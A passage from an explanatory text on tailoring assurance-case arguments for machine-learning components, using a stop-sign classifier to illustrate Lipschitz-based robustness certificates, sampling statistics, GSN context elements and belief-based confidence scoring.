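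Removing such a branch prevents that mistake, but cutting cannot add anything the general argument lacks. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) finds existing assurance work significantly less applicable to vision-language-action models, which drive from camera images and instructions in ordinary language. A pattern written for a stop-sign detector has no branch about an ambiguous instruction from a passenger, so an engineer who only cut it down would produce a tidy argument that omitted this new hazard.

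### What may go and what must stay

Engineers may remove an alternative they have not chosen, but they must keep any sub-goal that the parent claim needs, even when they have no evidence for it.

Whether an engineer can delete a sub-goal without breaking the argument depends on how the sub-goals support the parent claim. Suppose sub-goals A and B support a parent claim P. If they are alternatives, each is enough on its own, so P still follows from A after an engineer deletes B. If they support P jointly, both are needed, and P no longer follows once B is deleted. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes joint support in GSN as an "indivisible combination".

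Removing an alternative is straightforward when the definitions are clear. Suppose the context element for the stop-sign detector defines "robust" as keeping the required score in fog, in rain and with damaged signs. The team chooses the testing branch and deletes the proof and the adversarial search. The claim is still fully supported, because neither deleted branch concerned weather or damage. If the definition had also covered small changes in pixel values, the claim would have needed the proof as well as the weather tests. Even if the pattern has a diamond above these branches, they are alternatives only under some definitions of "robust".

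The sub-goal about data representativeness is more tempting to delete. Suppose the parent claim is that the detector misses a stop sign in at most 5 per cent of the relevant frames on British roads. One sub-goal is that it met this limit on the test images, and the other is that those images are representative of British roads. The detector missed 3 per cent in the test, but the team took all its pictures between May and September, so none contains snow.

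If the team deleted the second sub-goal, the argument would consist of one claim and one good test report. Nothing in the report would be false, but it would not establish the claim. Suppose snow affects 4 per cent of the frames that the car will meet. If the detector performs as well in snow as elsewhere, it will miss 3 per cent overall. If it misses every sign in snow, the figure is

0.96 × 3% + 0.04 × 100% ≈ 6.9%

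The limit of 5 per cent lies between the two, so the test cannot show whether the detector meets it. If the team found that snow affects only 1 per cent of frames, the worst case would be about 4 per cent. That is within the limit, but the misses would be concentrated on a few days when the detector detected no stop signs.

The same joint support appears in safety cases for the most capable AI systems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One item of evidence is a successful test of an emergency protocol for taking down a dangerous system. The test supports the claim above it only together with a side-claim that the testing represents real-world conditions.

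The team with no winter pictures has two honest options. It can narrow the claim to British roads without snow, which the test does support, but then someone has to ensure that the car does not drive in snow. Or it can keep the original claim, leave the representativeness goal in place, and mark that goal as undeveloped to show the gap. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) describes an argument in this state as valid but unsupported, so the case as a whole is not yet sound. Such a case can justify a plan to collect pictures in January, but not a decision to drive the car then.

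Turning the sub-goal into an assumption is better than deleting it, because a reviewer can at least see the assumption. But SCSC advises that anything an author asserts without evidence should be self-evident to people who work in the field, and few of them would accept that pictures taken in summer represent roads in winter.

### The efficient assurance argument

A small argument may still be hard to check. Shankar and colleagues have a more useful standard than size, which they call efficiency. An assurance case is efficient if a sceptical reviewer can easily find its flaws by examining the individual steps, without testing or analysing the complete system. A reviewer who finds no flaws has good reason for confidence only if flaws would have been easy to find.

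They illustrate this with programs that share a computer and must not interfere with one another. An engineer could analyse how each program uses memory. The engineer could instead run the programs on a separation kernel, system software that keeps them apart, and argue that the kernel works. The argument about the kernel may take substantial work, but engineers can reuse it. It is also easier to refute, because a failure of the kernel in any other project would count against it.

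Locherer and colleagues adapt the idea to AI safety components in machinery and give the efficient argument four characteristics.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance-driven development and reusable artefacts | Engineers build the argument along with the component, using tools and methods that they already know and have qualified | The team plans the fog tests before training the model and runs them with a tool that it has already checked |
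| Precise claims | Each safety requirement becomes a measurable property of the model | A minimum score at a stated density of fog, instead of "robust" |
| Validatable models and assumptions | An assessor can understand the model, the environment and the problem | A compact network and a list of the weather conditions in which the car will drive |
| Rigorous chain of reasoning and evidence | An assessor can follow how each claim divides into others and can evaluate the evidence | Each claim about fog leads to a particular test report |

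Of the five design strategies that Shankar and colleagues listed, only architectural separation of concerns has no counterpart among the four. It means dividing a system so that its parts can affect each other only through defined channels. Engineers cannot divide the inside of a neural network this way, but they can separate the network from a simpler component that monitors it, so the strategy seems worth keeping for the system around the model.

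Cutting the argument mainly makes its reasoning easier to follow, because the assessor has fewer steps to work through. It doesn't make the terms more precise, so if "robust" was vague in the general argument, it is just as vague after the engineer deletes two of the three branches. The separation kernel also shows why not everything general should be cut. A broad claim about a trusted tool can be the strongest part of a specific argument, because other projects have had many chances to prove it wrong.

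The gain in efficiency is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Shankar and colleagues expect to quantify it once they have enough data on the costs of certification. To support their version, Locherer and colleagues compare it with the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation, neither of which mentions assurance arguments, but do not take a component through certification. They expect that smaller firms may have serious trouble paying for qualified tools and finding the staff to set them up.

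### Keeping only the branches that pass

A team could abuse the freedom to remove alternatives by trying all three robustness branches and, after failing two, delivering an argument that contains only the third. Suppose an inadequate detector has a 10 per cent chance of passing each check by luck, and the checks are independent. Its chance of passing at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A reader who sees only the branch that passed will think the chance was 10 per cent.

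The rule for removal covers a branch that the team never tried, or one that gave no answer, such as a proof that ran out of computing time. A result that contradicts the parent claim has to stay in the argument until the team improves the detector or narrows the claim. For example, if an adversarial search finds a tiny change that makes the detector miss a stop sign, the team has a counterexample to any claim that tiny changes make no difference.

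Teams can select in this way without meaning to deceive anyone. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists safety cases "drawn up to give the answer desired" among the failings that the inquiry identified. Shankar and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias whenever certification begins after the software is complete, and by then any gaps are likely to cost too much to fix. SCSC cautions that a bias towards finding support can reduce confidence in a case's conclusions, and recommends also looking for evidence against the claim.

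The usual reply is that the team should record every branch it rejects, with the reason. This fits SCSC's advice that an assurance case should include a history of design decisions and the reasons for them, along with any known deficiencies. To guard against selective pruning, the team also has to record whether it decided before or after seeing any results, and what those results were. A reviewer can dispute an entry such as "Proof not attempted; decided before training, because the purpose concerns fog and damaged signs", whereas "Not applicable" gives no reason to dispute. The team can keep the record outside the diagram and refer to it from a justification element, so that the rejected branches do not clutter the argument.

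A dishonest team can still leave a failed attempt out of the record or invent a reason for a removal afterwards. A published general argument gives some protection, because a reviewer can compare it with the finished version and ask about every missing branch. If the team wrote its argument from scratch, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. Even a published argument helps only with the alternatives its author thought to include.

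## Fitting the argument to one purpose, step by step

Confiance.ai, the French programme whose robustness argument has dozens of variants, turns a general argument into a specific one in six steps:

1. Select the engineering item that the claim is about, such as a data set or a trained model.
2. Select the property that the item needs.
3. Fetch the general argument for that property.
4. Adapt the argument to the context, the cost the team can bear and the confidence it needs.
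5. Identify the evidence to produce.
6. Update the engineering workflow with the activities that will produce the evidence.

Adeljouma and colleagues sketched software to support this work. An engineer would pick an item in a diagram of the workflow, see which properties apply to it, open the assurance case for one of them and use indicators to compare the available strategies. The software would then show the workflow again with the activities for the chosen strategy added.

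Before taking the first step, the team has to decide what the component is for. Otherwise it has no good reason to prefer one item or property to another.

### Fixing the purpose

The purpose consists of the component's role in its system, the conditions of use and the property that the team has to show. The stop-sign detector of Paterson and colleagues is a useful example because they also describe the vehicle around it. Software evens out the light in each camera frame, removes noise and resizes the picture. The detector then, at least conceptually, draws boxes around objects in one stage and labels what is in each box in a second. The results go into a database of objects near the car, which also takes in information from other channels. A decision component uses the database to steer, accelerate and brake.

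Each stage has its own ways of causing an accident. If the first stage misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it puts a sign in the wrong place, the car may stop abruptly on a motorway for a sign that applies only to traffic leaving it. If the second stage mistakes a stop sign for a give way sign, the car may roll through a junction where it should have stopped. How much these errors matter depends on the vehicle. If the same network were used overnight to update a road map, no car would brake in response to its output, and most of these hazards would disappear.

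The rest of this section works through a claim about the second stage, the classifier, and errors caused by faint disturbances in the pixel values, such as noise left after the clean-up. All the figures for this claim are invented unless a source is named. The classifier is a separate network whose role is to label colour crops of 32 by 32 pixels, cut out along the edges of the box. (Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a model that does both stages in one network.) The conditions of use are British roads, with the ranges of weather, light and sign condition in the detector's robustness requirement. The hazard is that a disturbance changes "stop" into another label and the car fails to halt.

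The team now has to turn a requirement on the component into one on the model. Suppose the first version reads "Noise that remains after pre-processing shall not change the label of a stop sign". To make this testable, the team must state how much noise remains and how many changed labels the vehicle can tolerate.

The amount of noise comes from the camera. Suppose measurements show that the remaining noise has a root-mean-square size of at most half a grey level, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A crop has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Euclidean norm of the noise is at most

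√3,072 × 0.5/255 ≈ 0.109

The team rounds this up to 0.11 and writes the requirement on the model:

*For at least 95 per cent of stop-sign crops from the defined environment, the classifier outputs "stop" and keeps that output under every pixel disturbance of size 0.11 or less.*

This 95 per cent is different from the one in the detector's first safety requirement, under which the detector must correctly detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames within 80 metres in actual driving. The new figure is the share of crops that would keep the right label under the worst disturbance of a given size. A crop that fails this test may still get the right label in every frame the camera takes. The team still needs ordinary tests of the whole detector, because it could meet the new requirement and fail the earlier one. If the first stage missed 3 per cent of signs and the second gave the right label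 to 95 per cent of the rest, the detector would be right in only 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92 per cent, of frames.

The tolerance for exceptions also has to come from the vehicle. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second supplies about 180 frames in that time. Five per cent of them is nine frames, and losing those probably does no harm if they are scattered. But if the exceptions are all views of the same few signs, 5 per cent could mean that the car is unprotected at one junction in twenty. Paterson and colleagues give two common ways to validate a requirement on a model: having experts in the field review it, and simulating a system that obeys it. A simulation for the stop-sign classifier should include clustered failures, because random failures alone would make the requirement look safer than it is.

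Paterson and colleagues want safety engineers and machine-learning developers to agree on the description of the environment together. In this example, writing the requirement takes both groups, because the safety engineers know how many frames the braking software can lose and the developers know that the model receives a 32-pixel crop rather than a road scene.

### Selecting the item, the property and the argument

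Once the purpose is fixed, the first three steps are short. The engineering item is the trained classifier. Its training data and the detector's first stage are separate items and need their own arguments.

This choice leaves a gap because noise in the full frame could also move the box that the first stage draws. If the box moves by one pixel, the whole crop shifts, and the values along every sharp edge in it may change by far more than half a grey level. A guarantee about small changes to a fixed crop does not cover this. The team therefore needs a separate goal, that noise of the expected size does not move the box enough to change the label, supported by evidence about both stages.

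The property is local robustness, which is the claim in the formal branch of the general argument. It holds at an image x if no change to x of size ε or less changes the answer of the classifier f. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call such a classifier ε-robust at x and call ε a radius of x. The property is "local" because it concerns only the images within ε of x. Robustness at one picture of a stop sign doesn't guarantee robustness at another, so a claim about the classifier as a whole also needs a rule for combining the results from many images.

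The third step is to fetch the robustness argument, whose top goal is still "The {ML system} is {robust}".

### Writing the purpose into the argument

Adapting the argument begins with its context. Recording the purpose in a context element beside the top goal, for example "Operating environment: British roads, day and night", can make the claim less clear. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) explains why.

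Graydon takes an example from the GSN standard, in which the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" has a context element reading "Control System Definition". A reader could understand the element in at least three ways:

- The author claims that the system, as people operate it, matches the definition. A reviewer has to check this, because the conclusion may fail if it is false.
- The author is identifying which system the goal is about. This clarifies the goal and is neither true nor false.
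- The author is naming a document where the reader can find details. The effect on the argument is then unclear, since the reader might take anything from the document.

The element about British roads is ambiguous in the same way. It could be a claim that the car will drive only on British roads, a limit on what the goal covers, or a reference to a description of those roads.

The danger is greatest when several people share a review. Graydon imagines one reviewer who sees a list of hazards in a context element and thinks it only explains the term "hazard list". A second reviewer, working on a lower part of the argument, reads the same element as a claim that the list is complete and assumes that someone has checked it. Neither checks, and the system may enter service with a significant hazard unaddressed. The conditions for this mistake are common. In the scoping pattern of AMLAS, for example,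 the description of the environment is a context element. Paterson and colleagues accept that an argument for the sufficiency of each such document may be appropriate, but they leave these arguments out of the diagram to keep it clear. An engineer who fills in the pattern as drawn could easily leave them out of the safety case too.

Graydon's remedy is to use context elements only to explain terms. Each has the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its meaning, with a document reference if that helps. A reader should be able to replace X with Y wherever X occurs below that point. An author may not give a term two meanings in the same part of the argument, define a term through itself, or choose a term whose ordinary meaning would mislead. Anything that could be false must go elsewhere, usually into a goal.

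Graydon demonstrates this on a published argument for an insulin pump. The original argument covers "credible hazards" and has a list of them attached as context. The revised version covers "identified credible hazards", defines these as the hazards in the hazard log, and adds a goal that the log contains all credible hazards. This turns the list's completeness, which was only implied in the original, into an explicit claim that needs support.

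The same treatment of the stop-sign classifier separates one vague context element into a definition and two goals:

- *Context:* "Defined environment : the roads, weather, light and sign conditions listed in section 2 of the environment description, version 3".
- *Goal:* "The defined environment includes all the conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself".
- *Goal:* "The car does not drive itself outside the defined environment".

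The two goals belong in the argument for the vehicle, because evidence about a classifier cannot support them. "Defined environment" is a better term than "operating environment", which most readers would take to mean wherever the car operates.

The notation does not enforce any of this. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published seven years after Graydon's paper, still lets a context element hold either a reference or a statement. It also describes a contextual statement as making an assertion, which an explanation of a term does not do. Graydon concedes that the rule makes arguments wordier and that few published examples were available to test it on. A team can still follow the rule without breaking the standard, and the extra words are worthwhile because the team then knows which parts of the purpose someone has to prove.

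### Closing the choices

The general argument leaves open the criterion, the norm and the method. For the criterion, the team picks the share of samples at which the classifier is robust. The requirement adds that the label must also be correct, which makes the criterion the same as the one that Brau and colleagues call robust accuracy:

Acc(f, ε) = P( f(X) = Y and f is ε-robust at X )

Here X is an image drawn at random from the conditions of use and Y is its true label. The condition f(X) = Y is needed because a classifier may be robust at an image it mislabels, such as a stop sign it confidently labels "give way".

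The team picks the Euclidean norm, also called the L2 norm, because the camera measurements give the root-mean-square size of the noise, which converts directly into this norm. A radius of 0.11 covers a change of half a grey level in every value of the crop, or a change of 28 grey levels in a single value. It covers very little of the change that weather can cause, since a fog that brightened every value by just 10 grey levels would have a norm of about 2.2, twenty times the radius. Paterson and colleagues warn that measures of local robustness can lose their meaning for safety, and their verification pattern includes a justification element for explaining why a formally specified property represents the intent of the requirement. The justification here can refer to the camera measurements, but it would fail if the team had taken 0.11 from a research benchmark.

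For fog, Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert, a tool that measures the disturbance as an amount of fog instead of a distance between pixel values. In their illustrative plot, the detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5, and the argument holds if normal operation stays below that level. The fog and noise claims are both about robustness, but they need separate goals because their radii measure different things.

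The last open choice is the method. The team selects a Lipschitz-constrained design, mainly because it gives a guarantee for each image from a single run of the network.

### How the margin gives a guaranteed radius

A classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Let F(x) be the list of scores for image x. F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all images x and x′

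so that moving the image by a distance d can move the scores by at most L × d. The margin m is the difference between the highest score and the second highest.

For the label to change, some other score has to catch up with the winner. Suppose the winning score falls by a and the other rises by b. Then a + b must be at least m. The cheapest way to achieve this, measured by the Euclidean norm, is for each score to move half the distance, which changes the scores by

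√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2

Any other split, or any movement in the remaining scores, makes the change larger. But a disturbance of size d can move the scores by no more than L × d. It therefore cannot change the label if L × d is smaller than m/√2, which gives the guaranteed radius

r = m / (√2 × L)

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) credits the equivalent condition, m > √2 × L × ε, to Tsuzuku and colleagues.

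With L = 1 and ε = 0.11, a crop needs a margin above 0.156. A crop that scores 0.62 for "stop" and 0.31 for "give way" has a margin of 0.31 and a guaranteed radius of about 0.22, so it passes. Another crop that scores 0.48 and 0.37 has a margin of 0.11 and a radius of about 0.08, so it has no certificate at the required size. Its label may still survive every disturbance of size 0.11, because the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different label, and the true distance may be much greater. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that this bound cannot be improved using the Lipschitz constant and the margin alone, because some function with the same constant and margin changes its answer at exactly that distance.

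The network has to be designed to have a small, known L. A network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the network does too. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the constant is the spectral norm of the matrix, the greatest factor by which it can stretch any input. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

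Ordinary training provides no such limit. If each of ten layers has a constant of 2, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the margin of 0.31 would guarantee a radius of about 0.0002. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not increase the radius, because it would multiply both m and L by ten. Brau and colleagues explain that a usable certificate needs both a network with a known constant and training that increases the margins.

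### Identifying the evidence

To support the claim, the team now has to show that L is at most 1, that enough crops have a sufficient margin and the right label, that those crops represent the defined environment, and that the mathematics applies to the computer in the car.

**The Lipschitz constant.** In the general argument, a single goal about a layer carries the GSN symbol for repetition. The example classifier has five layers with weights, so this goal becomes five, each supported by a calculation of one spectral norm. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that computers can only approximate a spectral norm. Power iteration, one standard method, approaches the true value from below, and Gram iteration approaches it from above. Only an estimate from above is safe. If the team underestimated each of the five norms by 1 per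 cent, the true bound on L would be 1.01⁵, or about 1.05, and crops with margins between 0.156 and 0.164 would have invalid certificates.

**The share of crops.** Suppose the team runs the classifier on 10,000 stop-sign crops, and for 9,560 of them the label is "stop" and the guaranteed radius exceeds 0.11. The observed share is 95.6 per cent, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. A one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the true share is approximately

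0.956 − 1.645 × √(0.956 × 0.044 / 10,000) ≈ 0.953

or 95.3 per cent, which is above the required 95. By the same formula, the smallest count that would have passed is about 9,535. The team should work this out before the test, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark after seeing the result.

The count has to exclude crops whose label is stable but wrong. If 110 of the 9,560 certificates had been for "give way", the count would be 9,450, and the claim would fail.

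**The sample.** The lower bound is valid only if the crops are independent. If the 10,000 crops were 20 nearly identical frames from each of 500 passes of a stop sign, the team would learn little more from them than from 500 crops. In the extreme case where all 20 frames from a pass give the same result, the lower bound falls to about 94.1 per cent and the claim fails, although the observed share is still 95.6 per cent. Taking one crop from each of 10,000 separate passes avoids this.

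The crops must also be a random sample from the defined environment, so the team cannot use the deliberately difficult verification pictures that Paterson and colleagues recommend. The team should keep those for another claim.

The proof of the formula assumes exact numbers, but a computer rounds them, and the caution built into the certificates does not always absorb the errors. Murray tested three image classifiers, using a certifier whose code had been formally verified, and found pairs of images that broke its guarantees. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the broken guarantees had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter on the road. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii that researchers normally use for these classifiers, a search found no certified test image whose guarantee rounding could break.

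Murray then deliberately altered the weights, adding a huge constant to each unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This made almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but it greatly magnified the rounding errors. The accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray's search overturned 24 of those certificates. For a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, the search overturned 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent.

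A network that the team trained itself is unlikely to have such weights by accident. The risk is greater if the team starts from weights that someone else supplied, as Paterson and colleagues propose to save time. The car's computer may also store the model at lower precision than the development machine. Murray addresses rounding error by calculating a limit on it and requiring a correspondingly larger margin. The larger margin removed few certificates on most of the networks in the experiments, but all of these were dense networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. In the stop-sign example the team has 9,560 certificates and needs 9,535, so the claim would fail if the stricter check removed 40.

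### Before and after

The table compares a simplified version of the general argument with the specific one. The document names, section numbers and figures are invented.

| Part of the argument | General argument | Specific argument |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The {ML system} is {robust} | For at least 95 per cent of stop-sign crops from the defined environment, the classifier outputs "stop" and keeps that output under every pixel disturbance of size 0.11 or less |
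| Context | {Definition of robustness} | Classifier : the second stage of the detector, model version 4.1. Stop-sign crop : a 32 by 32 colour picture cut out along a box around a stop sign. Defined environment : the conditions in section 2 of the environment description. Size : the Euclidean norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Choice of criterion | One of three | Share of samples with a correct and robust label |
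| Choice of norm | One of two | Euclidean |
| Choice of method | Five families of design method, or verification after training | Lipschitz-constrained design |
| Repeated goal | {Layer} has a Lipschitz constant of at most {bound}, once for each layer | Five goals, one for each layer, all with a bound of 1 |
| Goal about results | The model meets {criterion} on {test data} | The certification report records correct labels with a radius above 0.11 for 9,560 of 10,000 crops |
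| Goal about the data | {Test data} represent {environment} | The 10,000 crops are a random sample from the defined environment, with one crop from each pass of a sign |
| Goal about the mathematical model | {Formal model} represents {deployed model} | At least 9,535 of the certificates also hold for the arithmetic of the car's computer |
| Solutions | {Design evidence}; {test results}; {data report}; {model comparison} | Spectral norm report, sections 1 to 5; certification report, section 3; sampling record, section 2; rounding analysis, section 4 |

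The specific argument is in some ways larger than the general one, with five goals about layers instead of one and four context elements instead of one. But its claims can be read in fewer ways, and an assessor can now refute the top goal by showing that the true share is below 95 per cent.

SCSC advises that the goal directly above a solution should state what the evidence itself shows, so the goal about results gives a count from a report. The inference from that count to a claim about all stop-sign crops then appears as a separate step, and a reviewer can question the statistics without disputing the report. SCSC also recommends referring to the exact section of a document and, where possible, pairing each solution with its own goal. If the solution were labelled only "Test results", a reader could not tell which results supported which claim.

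The table omits some claims that the purpose requires because the general argument for robustness doesn't cover them. The goal that noise does not move the box belongs in the argument for the whole detector, as do the tests of the first stage. The two goals about where the car drives belong in the argument for the vehicle. Until the team has supported these claims, the right-hand column, though complete as an argument about the classifier, is only part of an argument that the car will stop at stop signs.

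### Updating the workflow

In the sixth step, the team compares the solutions in the specific argument with its existing plan and adds whatever the plan lacks. A plan for an ordinary image classifier would include tests on separate data, but probably not a calculation of spectral norms or an analysis of rounding errors.

The comparison is most useful before training. A team that works through the first five steps with an already trained network will probably find that the network's Lipschitz bound is in the hundreds or thousands and that its certificates are useless. The team then has to train a new network or go back to the fourth step and choose another method.

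## Choosing between alternative lines of argument

The stop-sign team chose a Lipschitz-constrained design mainly because it gives a guarantee from a single run of the network, which saves computation. A team choosing between several branches also has to ask whether each method applies to its claim, how mature the method is, and how much confidence the finished branch would give.

Applicability comes before confidence, because even a trusted method is no use if it guarantees something other than the claim. The stop-sign claim uses the Euclidean norm, so the team could reject a method without scoring it if its guarantee covers only the maximum norm.

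The effort a method takes includes building the supporting argument it needs. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method of building assurance cases, gives the example of a team that replaces automated analysis of its code with human inspection. The team then has to argue that its reviewers are effective, instead of arguing that the analysis tool is sound. Some methods also need more computation in operation. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and outputs the most common label. With 1,000 copies per image and 30 frames per second, the car would need to run the network 30,000 times a second to label one sign.

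Maturity is harder to judge. Idmessaoud and colleagues recommend an explicit assessment of uncertainty for technologies like robust machine learning, combining qualitative and quantitative judgements.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The quantitative part uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents ignorance separately from evidence for or against a claim. For example, a light bulb in a closed room is either on or off. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 between the two states. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a person can also assign some of the total to the set {on, off}, meaning "one or the other, but I cannot tell which". The amount assigned to a set is its mass.

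Suppose Ana knows that a random switch turns the bulb on half the time. She gives a mass of 0.5 each to "on" and "off". Ben knows nothing about the bulb, so he gives a mass of 1 to {on, off}. If they had to name a single probability, both would probably say 50 per cent. But Ana's answer comes from knowing the switch, and Ben might change his completely once he learned how it worked.

The belief in a claim is the total mass of the sets that guarantee it. Disbelief is the belief in the claim's opposite, and uncertainty is whatever remains, so the three add up to 1. For the claim that the bulb is on, Ana has a belief of 0.5, a disbelief of 0.5 and no uncertainty, while Ben has an uncertainty of 1. Someone who sees a faint glow under the door might have a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, so the probability that the bulb is on would lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

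An engineer would respond differently to the two kinds of 50 per cent. If nobody has tested a detector, the team is in Ben's position and needs evidence. If good evidence shows that the detector fails half the time, more tests will not help, and the team has to improve the detector.

### From experts' answers to the top goal

Few experts think in masses, so the team asks for two more familiar judgements. One is a decision, from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", and the other is the expert's confidence in that decision. They are related to belief (Bel) and disbelief (Disb) as follows:

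Decision = (1 + Bel − Disb) / 2

Confidence = Bel + Disb

The decision equals the belief plus half the uncertainty. Ana and Ben therefore both have a decision of 0.5, but Ana's confidence is 1 and Ben's is 0. To turn an expert's answers into belief and disbelief, the team solves the two equations:

Bel = (Confidence + 2 × Decision − 1) / 2

Disb = (Confidence − 2 × Decision + 1) / 2

A decision of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.9 gives a belief of 0.85 and a disbelief of 0.05. Some pairs of answers are impossible, such as a decision of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.4, which would give a disbelief of −0.2. Someone who knows so little has no grounds for a decision so far from 0.5. The team has to rule out such pairs or ask again. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* also converts experts' decisions and confidence into Dempster-Shafer values, and reports a preliminary validation through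 a survey of safety experts.

The experts have to judge the inferences as well as the evidence, since a sound test report can still be a poor reason for the goal above it. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) criticised an earlier Dempster-Shafer method for leaving the inferences out. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* includes them by writing each step of the argument as a set of logical rules, with an uncertainty for each. For a goal G that rests on one premise P, the rules are "if P is true, G is true", with belief r, and "if P is false, G is false", with belief s. If the judgements are independent, then

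Bel(G) = r × Bel(P)

Disb(G) = s × Disb(P)

When a goal needs several premises jointly, its belief is r times the product of their beliefs. Any false premise counts against the goal, so the disbelief is

Disb(G) = 1 − (1 − s₁ × Disb(P₁)) × … × (1 − sₙ × Disb(Pₙ))

Suppose a test record and a claim that the sample is representative together support a robustness goal. The test record has a belief of 0.95 and a disbelief of 0.01, and the claim has a belief of 0.90 and a disbelief of 0.04. If r is 0.95 and both values of s are 1, the goal has a belief of about 0.81, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.14. The team uses these values as inputs to the next level and repeats the calculation until it reaches the top goal.

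Belief can only stay the same or fall along a chain of such steps. Ten inferences at 0.98 each leave a belief of at most 0.82, while two leave at most 0.96. A team that writes out its reasoning in full may therefore score lower than one that condenses the same reasoning into two steps. The scores of two branches are comparable only if both branches have a similar level of detail.

### Three methods for one robustness claim

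Idmessaoud and colleagues demonstrate their approach on the robustness of machine-learning models. To illustrate how scores could inform a choice of method, suppose a team is choosing between Lipschitz training, certified robust training and randomised smoothing to support a robustness claim. Lipschitz training limits how fast the model's scores can change as its input changes. Certified robust training calculates a bound on the worst result that a disturbance of a given size could cause, and adjusts the weights to improve that worst case. The beliefs and disbeliefs in the table are illustrative, and the other columns follow from them.

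| Method | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz training | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.955 | 0.93 |
| Certified robust training | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Such figures are calculated from expert judgements, not measured performance. A belief of 0.92 describes how far those judgements, passed up through the argument, support the claim at the top. It does not mean that 92 per cent of images have a guarantee, or that a Lipschitz-trained model is more accurate than the others or withstands larger disturbances.

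In this example, the experts have almost no objections to any of the methods. The probability that the claim is true lies between 0.92 and 0.99 for Lipschitz training, 0.89 and 0.99 for certified training, and 0.78 and 0.98 for smoothing. Smoothing ranks last because the experts are less sure about it, and further evidence could change that.

Some of that evidence may already exist. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes smoothing as a leading approach to certifying robustness, but one with a persistent gap between certified robustness and the robustness seen in practice. The paper narrows the gap with a less conservative statistical calculation and with Lipschitz continuity, which Lipschitz training also relies on. A team should therefore ask its experts for fresh judgements instead of reusing old scores, and may find that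 smoothing and Lipschitz training are no longer entirely separate alternatives.

### Subjective logic

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar scheme based on subjective logic, which also works with belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It builds on earlier work in which Herd, Zacchi and Burton used this logic to formalise safety contracts, and it covers a whole GSN argument. Every goal, assumption and item of evidence receives an "opinion", which consists of these three values and a base rate, the probability that the claim is true before anyone has seen evidence.

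The expected probability of a claim is its belief plus the base rate times its uncertainty. With the usual base rate of 0.5, this equals the decision in the French method. A lower base rate penalises ignorance more heavily, so a sceptical team could choose 0.1 instead. In the three-method example, Lipschitz training would then score about 0.93 and smoothing 0.80, so the gap between them would grow from 0.075 to about 0.13.

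Opinions can also come from data. With r successes, s failures and a standard prior weight of 2,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eighteen successes and no failures give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. A team with no data can use experts' judgements instead.

Each strategy in the argument determines how the team combines opinions. The team uses the logic's version of "and" if a goal needs all its sub-goals, and its version of "or" if any one is enough. When several sources support the same claim, the team fuses their opinions, with one formula for independent sources and another for dependent ones. Every supporting arrow also has two opinions about the conclusion, one for if the premise is true and one for if it is false. Similarly, the team can keep a goal conditional on an assumption, or use an opinion about the assumption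 to calculate an unconditional result.

In their worked example, Herd and colleagues gave each inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With perfect evidence, the top goal reached a belief of only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 was uncertainty from the inferences. With more realistic evidence, the top goal had a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic can give different beliefs for the same goal. Suppose a goal needs two sub-goals, each with a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and the inference is certain. The Dempster-Shafer formula gives a belief of 0.81. Subjective logic gives 0.87 with base rates of 0.5, because its "and" operator turns some of the uncertainty into belief. Both figures are valid under their own rules for handling ignorance.

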